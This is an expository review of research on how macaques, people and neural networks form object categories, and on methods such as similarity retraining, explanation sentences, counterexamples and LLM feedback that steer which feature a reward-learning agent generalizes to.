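Zhang and colleagues caution that their experiment doesn't show whether monkeys represent concepts such as "mammal" internally. A monkey that puts horses in one box and lizards in the other may know nothing about warm blood or milk. It may have learned a boundary between ranges of body shape and surface that happens to separate most mammals from most reptiles. The researchers conclude instead that many categories people name seem to be present in the visual appearance of objects, and that a primate brain can learn to pick them out without other knowledge.

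Psychologists who study people often distinguish a category, a group of things in the world, from a concept, the mental representation someone uses to sort them. Altschul, Jensen and Terrace (2017), in *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques*, point out that a choice between two categories is weak evidence of a concept, because an animal may need only a single cue to make it. In a set of houses and faces where only the houses have right angles, an animal can sort the set by looking for right angles.

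They therefore gave seven macaques a harder task. Each trial showed four pictures, one from each of four categories, and the monkey had to touch them in a fixed order of categories. A random order would be right once in 24 attempts. Three monkeys ordered photographs of birds, cats, flowers and people. The other four ordered fragments of paintings by Dalí, Gérôme, Monet and Van Gogh, each too small to show what the painting depicted. Both groups did far better than chance, although the pictures changed on every trial.

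Altschul and colleagues argue that a simple association between a feature and a reward can't explain this, but they allow that sophisticated statistical learning could. An image classifier learns in that way, and we can explain why it recognises Monet's brushwork without saying that it has a concept of Monet. Their experiment therefore makes single-cue explanations much less likely, but it doesn't settle whether the monkeys have concepts.

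How far a learner's category extends is more important for predicting what it will seek. Two monkeys that agree on horses and lizards might disagree about a dolphin, which is a mammal shaped like a fish. If a monkey trained only on land animals put dolphins with the mammals, appearance alone would be a poor explanation. If it put them with the fish, its category would match the human one on most pictures but fail on animals that look like one group and belong to another.

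### Rewards for combinations of colour and shape

Zhang and colleagues chose rules that people already had words for. Loggia, Cavanaugh and Conway, of the US National Eye Institute, instead made up objects whose value depended on both colour and shape, and studied how monkeys learned those values. In *Foraging for fruit*, presented in 2025, four macaques chose among four objects on a touchscreen every day for two years. Rewards varied smoothly from one colour or shape to the next. Knowing the average value of each colour and each shape helped, but wasn't enough to choose well, because an object's value also depended on the particular combination of the two.

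| Reward | Crescent | Disc |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 10 | 2 |
| Blue | 2 | 4 |

Yellow objects are worth 6 on average and blue ones 3, and crescents are worth 6 on average and discs 3. A learner that added up the values of colour and shape, as Brown and Young's model of maze agents does, would correctly choose the yellow crescent first. But it would rank the blue disc last, even though a blue disc is worth twice as much as a yellow one. To avoid that mistake, the learner has to know something about the combination of colour and shape.

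The macaques performed nearly as well as possible, and significantly better than a model that only added colour and shape. They also placed more value on objects that lay further inside a rewarded region. Loggia and colleagues interpret this as a sign of object concepts, since a learner with a concept should prefer clear examples to borderline ones.

The researchers used a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier inputs, to reconstruct how the monkeys had learned. The results suggested that the monkeys learned the average values of colours and shapes first and the combinations later, and that their default object concept, before they learned from the rewards, was "warm-and-blobby". This is an inductive bias, in that the monkeys favoured unfamiliar objects that were rounded and had warm colours such as red and orange.

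The study's title suggests an explanation, since many ripe fruits are round and warm-coloured. But the default is inferred from four animals' choices, which can't show whether it comes from evolution, from the fruit the monkeys had eaten or from something in the task. *Core knowledge and its limits* reports that when macaques learn something about a new food, they extend it to things of the same colour even if the shape changes. Eight-month-old human infants didn't favour colour in this way when the objects were food. A macaque's preference between colour and shape may therefore depend on whether it takes the object to be edible.

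### The same rewards, different categories

A follow-up, *State-space modeling reveals separable cognitive color and shape representations in macaques* (Loggia and Conway, 2026), changes part of this account. Four macaques spent four years choosing among objects drawn from 1,296 combinations of colour and shape. The researchers fitted a model in which a monkey sorts objects into a few categories that change with experience. This model predicted the monkeys' choices better than one that stored the value of each combination, with an average error of 0.43 compared with 0.58.

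The monkeys' categories depended mostly on shape at first, and colour became more important later. This is hard to reconcile with a default that includes warm colours, unless the preference for rounded shapes was much stronger than the preference for warm colours. By the end, the monkeys represented colour and shape largely separately. Loggia and Conway measured how strongly the two were linked in the categories and found a value of 0.08 for the monkeys, compared with 0.34 for models trained only to maximise reward.

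The reward-trained models and the monkeys faced the same reward scheme, but the models formed categories of specific colour-shape combinations, while the monkeys represented colour and shape separately. The rewards can't explain that difference, so it must come from the learners. The monkeys' separate representations are consistent with the 2025 finding that they did better than they would have by simply adding the values of the two features. A monkey can represent yellow and crescent separately and still learn that a yellow crescent is worth more than the two values added together.

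Representing features separately may also be more useful when the rewards change. If red objects became worthless, a monkey that represented colour separately from shape could learn this once and apply it to every shape. A learner with a category for each combination might have to learn it again for red crescents, red discs and so on. Loggia and Conway say that separate representations support flexible thinking, but they compared categories learned under one reward scheme, not how quickly the animals adapted to another.

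### Colour categories without colour words

A monkey that favours red and orange objects may not group them into one category, as English speakers do with the word "warm". Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, looked for colour categories in macaques, whose eyes and brains encode colour as people's do, and found none that the monkeys shared. One monkey had a category of its own, which suggests that macaques can form colour categories but don't converge on the same ones. Garside and colleagues conclude that shared categories require something more than vision, such as language.

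Long experience with useful colours may produce categories too. Feibes, Loggia and colleagues (2026), in *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, spent nine years teaching two monkeys the colours and shapes of twelve objects. The objects came in six hues, each at two levels of brightness. In a different task, the monkeys then saw a coloured blob and had to find its exact match among four options. If a monkey has colour categories, its mistakes should be biased towards particular colours.

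Each trained monkey's errors leaned towards four to six colours, while untrained monkeys' errors leaned towards only two, which the researchers attribute to unevenness in the colour scale. A second analysis, meant to separate categories from that unevenness, was inconclusive. The two trained monkeys had learned the same twelve objects, but their categories were centred on somewhat different colours.

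## Matching a network's object concepts to human ones

Researchers compare learners over a much wider range of things than colours by looking at which objects each learner treats as similar. If an agent's encoder grouped objects as people do, the agent should generalise a reward for one object first to others that people also consider similar, and it should be more likely to stop generalising where a person would.

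### The odd one out

A broad comparison needs objects that weren't picked to suit a theory. *THINGS* (Hebart, Dickter and colleagues, 2019) provides 1,854 object concepts, sampled systematically from American English nouns for concrete things that people can picture and name. It includes 26,107 photographs, with at least 12 for each concept.

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three of these objects and chooses the one least like the other two. The person isn't told what kind of similarity counts and doesn't have to name anything. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* describes 4.7 million such judgements from 12,340 online participants. There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three of the 1,854 concepts, and the judgements cover less than 0.5% of them. To fill in the rest, researchers fitted a model that scores every object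 on several dozen dimensions, such as how metallic or food-related it is, and predicts people's choices from the scores.

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to determine which of three objects is a network's odd one out. Researchers compute the dot product of the network's representations for each pair of objects. The pair with the highest dot product counts as the most similar, and the remaining object is the odd one out.

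A green lizard looks more like a cucumber than like a brown dog, but the lizard and the dog are both animals. Suppose a network represents each object by two numbers, one for greenness and one for being an animal: (3, 1) for the lizard, (3, 0) for the cucumber and (0, 1) for the dog.

| Pair | Similarity | Similarity with the animal number multiplied by 4 | Odd one out if this pair is the most similar |
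|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and cucumber | 9 | 9 | Dog |
| Lizard and dog | 1 | 16 | Cucumber |
| Cucumber and dog | 0 | 0 | Lizard |

The original network picks the dog as the odd one out, but after the change it picks the cucumber, as most people probably would. The network already represented which objects were animals but gave this little weight, so the change added no information. A network that fails the odd-one-out task may therefore still contain the information a learner needs to find the human category.

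*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) used this method and reported that larger ImageNet networks classified photographs more accurately but did not consistently agree more with people about the odd one out. Networks trained on pictures paired with text, or on larger and more varied sets of labelled pictures, agreed with people substantially more.

### Learning from pictures that never repeat

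Agreement about similarity is useful to a designer only if it predicts what a learner does with feedback. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*. They had people learn categories and rewards from THINGS photographs, then checked which networks' representations best predicted the choices people made as they learned.

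In the category task, people delivered gifts to two dinosaurs with opposite tastes. On each of 120 trials they saw one photograph, chose a dinosaur and found out whether they were right. Each person's rule depended on one of three dimensions: how metallic the object was, how closely it was related to food, or how closely it was related to animals. The boundary split each person's photographs in half. In the reward task, people chose between two photographs on each of 60 trials and then saw the reward for both. The rewards ran from 0 to 100 along one of the same three dimensions.

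No photograph appeared twice, so people could not succeed by memorising pictures, as the monkeys apparently did with violins and chopsticks. People still found the relevant feature within a few trials. The analysis excluded 7 of 98 people from the category task and 17 of 99 from the reward task because they scored below 50%.

The researchers then passed the same photographs through 86 pretrained networks. For each network, they gave a simple linear learner the representations and feedback from the trials a person had already completed, and had it predict the next one. Such a learner gives each number in the representation a weight and adds up the results. They compared its predictions with what the person actually chose, whether or not the choice was correct:

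fit = 1 − (prediction error using the network) / (prediction error of guessing)

The prediction error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, summed over trials. Random guessing would give a fit of 0. No network reached 0.2, which corresponds to giving a typical choice a probability of about 57%. People's choices are partly random, especially before they have found the rule, so even an excellent model would fall well short of 1.

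| | Category task | Reward task |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 91 | 82 |
| Top places taken by CLIP models | 7 | 6 |
| Representations that beat the task's own scores | 16 of 86 | 7 of 86 |
| CLIP models among these | 14 | 6 |

In Demircan and colleagues' comparison, one CLIP model, a large vision transformer, ranked first in both tasks. The "task's own scores" in the table are the human-derived dimensions from which the researchers built the rules. CLIP could predict people's responses better than these scores did because it sometimes made the same mistakes as people.

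Networks with a better fit also tended to have higher accuracy on the tasks (a correlation of 0.73), closer resemblance to the human-derived scores (0.67), more training pictures (0.52) and more weights (0.48). These advantages often occur together, and CLIP models had trained on 400 million to 2 billion pictures, so Demircan and colleagues compared networks with the same design and training pictures. CLIP's training on pictures and text gave a better fit than SimCLR's training on pictures alone at every size, and combining the two gave the best fit.

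However, the SimCLR networks in this comparison resembled the human-derived scores more closely than the CLIP networks did, so that resemblance can't explain why CLIP predicted people better. The researchers acknowledge that the captions may have carried information that altered copies of a picture lack.

### Three attempts to make networks more human-like

Demircan and colleagues also tested networks that other researchers had adjusted to be more like people. Harmonization trains a network to rely on the parts of a picture that people find important. DreamSim retrains networks on people's judgements of how similar synthetic pictures are. A third method, gLocal, transforms a network's representations to fit the odd-one-out judgements while keeping each picture near its original neighbours.

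None of these methods consistently improved the prediction of people's choices. Harmonization and gLocal improved it for some networks but not others, although both raised average accuracy on the tasks. DreamSim made it worse. The gLocal result is the most surprising, because gLocal learned from the same judgements that supplied the tasks' rules.

The linear learner may already have been making much of the same adjustment as gLocal. In the lizard example, multiplying the animal number by 4 changed the odd one out, but a learner that receives feedback about animals can raise the weight on that number without gLocal. If this is the explanation, human-like representations should help most in the first few trials, when the feedback still fits many categories. The comparison of methods combined all the trials, so it could have hidden an early advantage.

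The experiment differs from an agent's situation in other ways. The networks' representations stayed fixed, the linear learner did not have to explore, and people in the reward task saw the reward for the picture they had rejected. The three rules came from dimensions that people already use to judge similarity, so a category like "harvestable things" might be much harder to find in the same representations.

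### Retraining networks at several levels

Muttenthaler and colleagues thought that networks differed from people mainly in how they related broad categories. For example, a standard vision transformer represented lizards much like some plants and fruits because their textures, colours or backgrounds were similar. Correcting this required far more judgements than people could supply, so the researchers trained one network to imitate people and used it to train the others.

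They began with SigLIP and fitted a transformation of its representations to the THINGS judgements:

new representation = W × old representation + b

Here W is a table of weights and b is a list of numbers. The researchers fitted both to estimates of how people's choices would divide among the three objects, so that the network would also reflect human uncertainty. The transformation raised SigLIP's agreement with people from 44% to 62%. People disagree about many triplets, so the researchers put the highest achievable agreement at about 67%.

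The transformed SigLIP then served as the teacher. The researchers used its representations to sort ImageNet's photographs into 500 clusters, and drew 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For every triplet, they calculated the teacher's probability of leaving out each picture. For pictures A, B and C, the probability of leaving out C is

e^(similarity of A and B / τ) ÷ (the sum of the same quantity over all three pairs)

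where τ controls how decisive the answers are. With the similarities of 9, 16 and 0 from the lizard example and τ set to 10, the teacher would leave out the cucumber with probability 59%, the dog with 29% and the lizard with 12%. A network that learns from these numbers also learns that the dog was a reasonable second choice.

Finally, the researchers retrained several vision transformers to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights. They call the set of 10 million triplets AligNet. No person judged any of these triplets, so the set's information about human similarity comes from THINGS, through the teacher.

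### Gains at each level

To test the retrained networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. The dataset, Levels, has three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets show pictures from three different categories, fine triplets show three pictures from the same category, and class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and the researchers compared the networks' choices with the majority's.

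| Triplets | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Class boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains came on the coarse triplets, where the weakest network had barely done better than guessing. Most networks also improved on the fine triplets. Several had little room to improve on the class-boundary triplets because they had already learned to separate categories during ordinary training.

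The retrained networks agreed with the majority on coarse triplets more often than one person typically agreed with the other four. Individual choices vary, so a network that has learned the average of many people's choices can predict a majority better than a single person does, without being a better judge of similarity.

Retraining also helped with other tasks. When the networks had to learn new classes from one labelled picture each, it improved results for 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. It consistently raised accuracy when the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of the same broad categories. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, it raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points.

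Muttenthaler and colleagues report no test of a network that learned from reward. In their closest test, a network learns from one labelled picture, but the researchers supply the label and decide which classes exist. Demircan and colleagues tested gLocal, an earlier method from some of the AligNet researchers, but not AligNet itself. It is therefore unknown whether AligNet would bring a reward learner's categories closer to human ones.

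Retraining moved the network's representation of lizards closer to those of other animals and away from those of plants, so a reward for a lizard should carry over more readily to a dog and less readily to a cucumber. That would help a designer who wanted to reward animals but hinder one who wanted to reward green things. In the farm example, retraining might keep an agent rewarded for collecting pumpkins from collecting traffic cones too, but it would not settle whether the agent should collect wild berries.

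### Eight classes instead of a thousand

In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) made networks' similarities more human without using human judgements, by training the networks from scratch on very broad labels. To make the labels, they took the representations of a pretrained network, such as CLIP, and found the direction in which ImageNet's photographs varied most. Splitting the photographs at the median along that direction gave two classes, and also splitting them along the next two directions gave 2³ = 8.

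Each network's score was the correlation between its ranking of pairs of THINGS concepts, from most to least similar, and a ranking based on people's judgements. Networks trained on eight CLIP-derived classes scored higher than networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and higher than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP. The eight-class network was closer to people's judgements than the 1,000-class network for 82% of the concepts. Training on coarse classes with about 1% of the photographs also gave a higher score than training on the 1,000 classes with all the photographs.

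Mehta and Bonner found similar trends with classes derived from DINOv3, which, unlike CLIP, learns without captions. This suggests that the trends don't come only from what CLIP learned from captions. They also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. These distinctions are close to three of the rules that the monkeys learned. Networks trained on the handmade classes also matched human similarity better than the 1,000-class networks, though not as well as those trained on the classes derived from CLIP.

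Training on coarse classes was not enough by itself to make a network match the brain. Networks trained on classes based on raw pixels, which separate pictures by properties such as brightness and contrast, matched activity in higher visual areas of human and monkey brains less well than an untrained network did.

A network can score well on this measure by keeping animals, food and vehicles apart, because most pairs among the 1,854 concepts, such as a gorilla and an engine, come from different broad groups. Even when Mehta and Bonner reported results for animals or vehicles separately, they compared each concept with all the others, not just those in its own group. Their networks might do well on the coarse triplets in Levels and poorly on the fine ones. Mehta and Bonner accept that recognising particular kinds of object requires further learning.

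A reward that separates two kinds of object is an even coarser signal than eight classes. These results suggest that a few broad distinctions can make a network's similarities resemble human ones, if they are the right distinctions. An agent rewarded for yellow things would learn a distinction closer to the pixel-based classes.

### Dimensions that recur

If networks with different designs learned the same features on their own, a designer could expect an agent's encoder to contain those features whatever its design. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for such features in 162 vision models. They measured how similar each model's representations of 22,248 THINGS photographs were to one another, and summarised the similarities with 50 dimensions per model. Each dimension gives every photograph a score of zero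 or more, and two photographs count as similar if they score highly on the same dimensions.

The researchers then paired each model's dimensions with those of every other model and scored each dimension by its average agreement. A score of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means that the dimension recurs perfectly in every other model. The 8,100 dimensions scored from almost 0 to 0.54. Independent runs on the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension scored well below what was achievable.

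For each of 1,059 dimensions, people judged what the 64 highest-scoring photographs had in common. They could recognise no theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. About 80% of the most shared dimensions grouped objects by what they were, sometimes together with how they looked.

Models with more widely shared dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. Within each model, the more shared half of the dimensions predicted 42% of the choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Neither a model's size nor its ImageNet accuracy explained how many shared dimensions it had, and the researchers found no significant effect of architecture.

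This is some of the best evidence that different networks arrive at concepts people recognise. But the dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to its similarities as the shared ones did. A reward could become attached to one of these model-specific dimensions, and the agent would then seek a category that people have no name for, as some maze agents apparently did when they sought brightness in the green channel.

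The choice of models may also exaggerate the agreement. Developers built most of them for tasks that people find useful, and many learned from the same or similar photographs. Among 23 networks with the same architecture and training pictures but different tasks, those that classified objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than those that learned tasks such as removing noise. Mahner and colleagues describe the convergence as "far from complete".

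### The same objects beside a deer

People's judgments of which objects are similar can also change with context, so there may be no single fixed set of similarities for a network to match. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. An ordinary network grouped the canoe with the cart, since both are vehicles, and left out the dog. When the context was a picture of a deer, people grouped the cart with the dog instead.

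The researchers built a model in which the context picture changes the weight of each direction in the representation. They applied it to several networks, including ones that Muttenthaler and colleagues had retrained. The table shows how often the retrained networks matched people's choices.

| Retrained network | No further change | Fixed adjustment | Adjustment for context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
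| SigLIP | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Further training on the new judgements helped these networks only slightly when the adjustment was the same for every triplet. Letting the adjustment vary with context added about 9 percentage points.

However, people in this experiment originally saw nine pictures and picked the two most similar to the one in the centre. Born and colleagues converted these answers into odd-one-out choices by adding a picture that the person had not picked and treating it as the odd one out. They acknowledge that this assumes the two chosen pictures are more similar to each other than to the third. But the people who saw the deer were looking for things like a deer, and may never have compared the dog with the cart. A network without the context picture lacked the picture that people were matching the others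 to, so it was bound to do worse.

The results still show that how similar objects seem depends on why someone is comparing them. People group a pumpkin with carrots in a field and with lanterns at Halloween. An agent whose encoder has one fixed set of similarities will favour one of these groupings until it learns otherwise from rewards.

### How far do learners converge?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is the strongest form of the idea that different learners arrive at the same concepts. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it as the claim that networks' representations become more similar as the networks grow, even between image and text networks, which suggests that they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. If that model also matched human concepts, larger encoders would give agents more human-like categories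 without special training.

The shared dimensions that Mahner and colleagues found fit this hypothesis, but their finding that a model's size made no difference does not. Results from language models are also mixed. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 models which of two named things was more like a third, using 128 concepts from THINGS. Models trained to follow instructions organised the concepts more like people did. Model size and earlier training on pictures had little influence.

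The amount of convergence researchers find also depends on how they measure it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the evidence for the hypothesis comes from neighbour overlap, which counts how many of the pictures closest to a given picture in one network are also among the closest in another. This is a weak test, because two networks can place the same pictures closest to a carrot but arrange the rest differently. After a correction for chance agreement, neighbour overlap still grows with the size of the networks, but centred kernel alignment, which compares all the similarities at once, largely stops growing.

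*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same correction. It argues that some of the apparent convergence may come from accidental correlations, which have more opportunities to arise in larger networks.

For agents, agreement about near neighbours would be useful but limited. Two agents rewarded for carrots might both go on to collect parsnips, yet disagree about berries or bread. In work by Muttenthaler and colleagues, networks trained with different methods also organised broad categories quite differently after their original training. Retraining made them much more alike, but only because they learned from the same teacher.

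Even complete agreement about similarity would not determine where a category ends, because the boundary also depends on the examples, as it did for adults shown either three Dalmatians or three different animals. Two agents with identical encoders might both rank a turnip above a loaf of bread as a match for a carrot, yet one might collect only the turnip while the other collected both.

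## Telling an agent which feature earned the reward

Retraining an encoder on human similarity judgements can make useful features easier for an agent to learn, but it doesn't show the agent which of them earned a particular reward. Designers often know which feature it was and can name it. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents to predict sentences that named the feature. The sentences changed which of three equally rewarded features the agents followed, although the rewards stayed the same.

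### Odd in three ways at once

The agent moved around a small two-dimensional room with four objects and earned a reward of 1 for walking onto the odd one out. Unlike the odd-one-out judgements about THINGS photographs, this task has a right answer. In training, three objects looked the same and the fourth differed from them in colour, shape and texture. A room might contain three solid red circles and a striped green triangle. An agent could earn every reward by looking for a unique colour, a unique shape or a unique texture. It couldn't succeed by always seeking green things or triangles, because the colours, shapes and textures changed from room to room.

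The test rooms separated the three features, as in this example.

| Object | Colour | Shape | Texture | An agent picks it if it follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Circle | Solid | None of the three |
| 2 | Green | Circle | Solid | Colour |
| 3 | Red | Triangle | Solid | Shape |
| 4 | Red | Circle | Striped | Texture |

Some agents also had to predict two kinds of sentence during training. One kind described the object next to the agent. The other kind came after the agent's choice and explained the result, as in "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". Lampinen and colleagues trained three agents with sentences only about colour, three with sentences only about shape, three with sentences only about texture and three with no sentences.

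| Feature | Followed by agents without sentences | Followed by agents whose sentences named it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

The figures in the middle column add up to 95%, so agents given no sentences rarely chose the object with no unique feature. They had learned that uniqueness earned a reward, but they mostly looked for a unique colour, which the researchers describe as the simplest feature. Agents given sentences about texture chose by texture more than five times as often as agents given none.

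### What predicting a sentence does to the network

The agent's network has a shared part, which processes the image and remembers earlier ones, and several outputs that read from it. One output gives the probabilities of the actions, and another produces the sentence word by word. Training reduces a weighted sum:

total loss = reward-learning loss + image loss + 0.033 × sentence loss

The image loss measures how badly the network redraws what it sees. The sentence loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to each correct word, added up over the sentence.

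To predict "uniquely horizontal-striped", the shared part has to represent the texture of the chosen object and whether any other object has it. Colour doesn't help with this prediction, because striped objects come in many colours. Once the shared part represents unique texture, the action output can use that representation, and a reward can strengthen the connection between them. The agent never receives the sentences as input, so it doesn't need them in the test.

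This explains how texture becomes available, but not why the agent prefers it to colour, which is still easy to see. The reason may be timing. On their ordinary tasks, Lampinen and colleagues found that agents learned to predict the sentences well before they mastered the task. If the same happened here, the agent learned the named feature first, and gradient starvation would then have slowed its learning of colour, as the designer wanted. The researchers did not test for this.

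The method also works only if the agent can tell what the words mean. "Striped" was unambiguous because the agent saw stripes on objects of many shapes and colours. On the imaginary farm, "correct because it is a crop" would not help an agent that started with no language, since it could still take "crop" for a colour word. The designers would need to also apply "crop" to white cotton, or explain it using words the agent had already learned from more varied examples.

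A designer who uses this method must know the right feature and be able to name it in every training episode. In the experiment this was easy, because a program generated both the rooms and the sentences. The designer doesn't have to list the wrong features, which is an advantage because nobody would have thought to list brightness in the green channel for the yellow-line maze agents.

### Did the content of the sentences matter?

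The three groups with sentences had the same rewards and the same kind of extra task, but each group followed the feature that its own sentences named. Extra practice at predicting words can't explain that difference, so this comparison is the best evidence that the content of the sentences affected which feature the agents followed.

Lampinen and colleagues ran further controls on a different task, in which the odd object was unique in only one respect and the other features came in pairs. In two-dimensional rooms, agents with sentences solved 91% and agents without them solved 62%. In a three-dimensional version, they solved 93% and 30%, respectively.

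| Change to the training | Result in the two-dimensional task |
|---|---|
| Sentences fit the room but not what the agent was doing | Much slower learning |
| Sentences drawn at random from all possible rooms | No better than no sentences |
| Sentences as input, with nothing to predict | No benefit |
| Extra episodes with a reward for fetching, say, the "red" object | No better than no sentences |
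| Redrawing the image, with no sentences | Partial learning only (62%) |

The fourth row is surprising because Hill and colleagues had changed an agent's preference between colour and shape by teaching it words through reward. But they tested which feature an agent followed when both fit its rewards, whereas these controls tested how well agents learned a task with one right answer. Nobody ran the controls on the ambiguous rooms, so we don't know whether random sentences would have shifted the agents' preference there.

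### Training objects that break the correlation

A designer can also change the training objects instead of using sentences. A few rooms in which only texture earned the reward would count against colour and shape. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many such cases ordinary training needs, using two mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese usually sat on a dish, the agent learned to seek the cheese if the two were apart in about 1% of levels. When the cheese was usually in a corner, it had to be elsewhere in about 10% of levels for the agent to learn this. Letting an adversary choose the levels reduced that 10% to 1% or less.

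With this adversary, the designer doesn't need to know that the agent might confuse cheese with dishes, but still needs a suitable simulator and a correct reward. In further tests, one adversary succeeded even when the original training contained no levels separating the two, if its random edits could create them, so someone still has to write an editor that can move the cheese off the dish.

Existing data sometimes contains enough counterexamples. A robot in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) learned from demonstrations to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were more common against a white background. In tests against white, the robot often pulled horizontally when it shouldn't have and succeeded only 44% of the time. The researchers identified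 the demonstrations that led to these failures and rebalanced the data, which raised success to 84%. This method works only if the designers can recognise a failure.

Agents can also learn to break correlations themselves. In another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, only one feature earned rewards in each episode, and the agent had to work out which. It had three trials with a "magic wand" that could change one object's colour, shape or texture, then a fourth trial that separated the features and was worth ten times as much. In the harder version, agents that had learned to predict explanations chose correctly in the last trial 90.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for agents without explanations, which is about chance with four objects. The designers had to decide which features the wand could change.

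### A language model as judge

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model to find and correct an agent's confusion between a goal and its location. The agent learned to reach cheese that was always in or near the upper right corner of a maze. Two thirds of the way through training, they gave GPT-4 Turbo text descriptions of the agent's runs and asked how its goal might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries, the response noted that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.

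The researchers then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of runs. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts which run GPT-4 would prefer. The agent finished training in the original mazes with this new reward.

They repeated the experiment with training regions of different sizes around the corner. For seven of the sizes, the corrective reward improved performance on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. It did not help when the region was a single square. With a larger region, an agent that heads for the corner sometimes misses the cheese, and the corrective reward can penalise it. If the cheese is always in the corner, the agent never misses it during training, so there is nothing to penalise.

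GPT-4 solved only 10% of the mazes it tried, but it correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model can therefore be a useful judge of a task without being able to do it.

The researchers needed to know less about the confusion in advance, but they told GPT-4 that the goal was the cheese. GPT-4 also listed several other possible problems, and the researchers chose which one to pursue. Their text maps showed the cheese only as the number 10, so GPT-4 could not have noticed a confusion between its colour and shape.

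### When the person sees a different map

In all these methods, someone states the goal or supplies a correct reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine instead infers what a person values from their actions. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that the machine can infer the wrong reward if it assumes that the person sees the task the same way it does.

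In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know that any buildings are unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. In the grid version, buildings are blocks of dark blue squares, and a light blue square, called a notch, marks a way through. Someone who overlooks the notches puts them in the same category as walls.

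Suppose an observer thinks that Alice goes to her favourite place 95% of the time if she believes she can reach both the restaurant and the bakery, and always goes to the restaurant if she believes the bakery is closed off. These numbers are invented. The observer starts out treating all four explanations in the table as equally likely, then sees Alice go to the restaurant in two courtyard grids and to the bakery in one open grid, where she can walk there without using a notch.

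| Explanation | Restaurant, in each courtyard grid | Bakery, in the open grid | Probability after all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers bakery, knows about notches | 5% | 95% | 0.2% |
| Prefers bakery, overlooks notches | 100% | 95% | 90.7% |
| Prefers restaurant, knows about notches | 95% | 5% | 4.3% |
| Prefers restaurant, overlooks notches | 100% | 5% | 4.8% |

An observer that considers all four explanations gives a 91% chance that Alice prefers the bakery. One that assumes everyone knows about notches can choose only between the first and third rows, and puts the chance at 5%. After a single courtyard grid, the figures would be 35% and 5%. One grid is not enough to reveal Alice's preference, but the second observer would already be confident in the wrong answer.

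The researchers' models used every step of a path, so a detour around a notch also counted as evidence. When the simulated walker preferred the enclosed goal but overlooked the notches, the model that inferred only rewards confidently chose the wrong goal, while the model that also inferred how the walker saw the grid chose the right one.

The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In this difficult case, 70% inferred the right preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. People's average answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint model and 0.757 with the reward-only model, but each correlation is based on only four cases. The joint model also had an easy task, because the researchers had given it the two possible ways of seeing a notch. They acknowledge that real situations have countless more features.

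### Adding words to demonstrations and choices

Words can help narrow down which feature earned the reward. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combined demonstrations with instructions for a robot arm carrying a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The robot received the scene as 19 numbers, including the laptop's coordinates. For an instruction like "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marked which numbers mattered. Training then penalised the learned reward if it changed when the researchers altered any of the other numbers.

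The learned rewards picked the better of two paths up to 15% more often than those of an earlier method that also used language. On average, the earlier method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform comparably. When an instruction was vague, such as "Stay away", the language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the person was avoiding. Its suggestions included the correct interpretation 76.4% of the time.

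The designers had to give the language model a list of named quantities to choose from, though they did not have to say which features the robot might confuse. An agent that sees only pixels has no list of named quantities.

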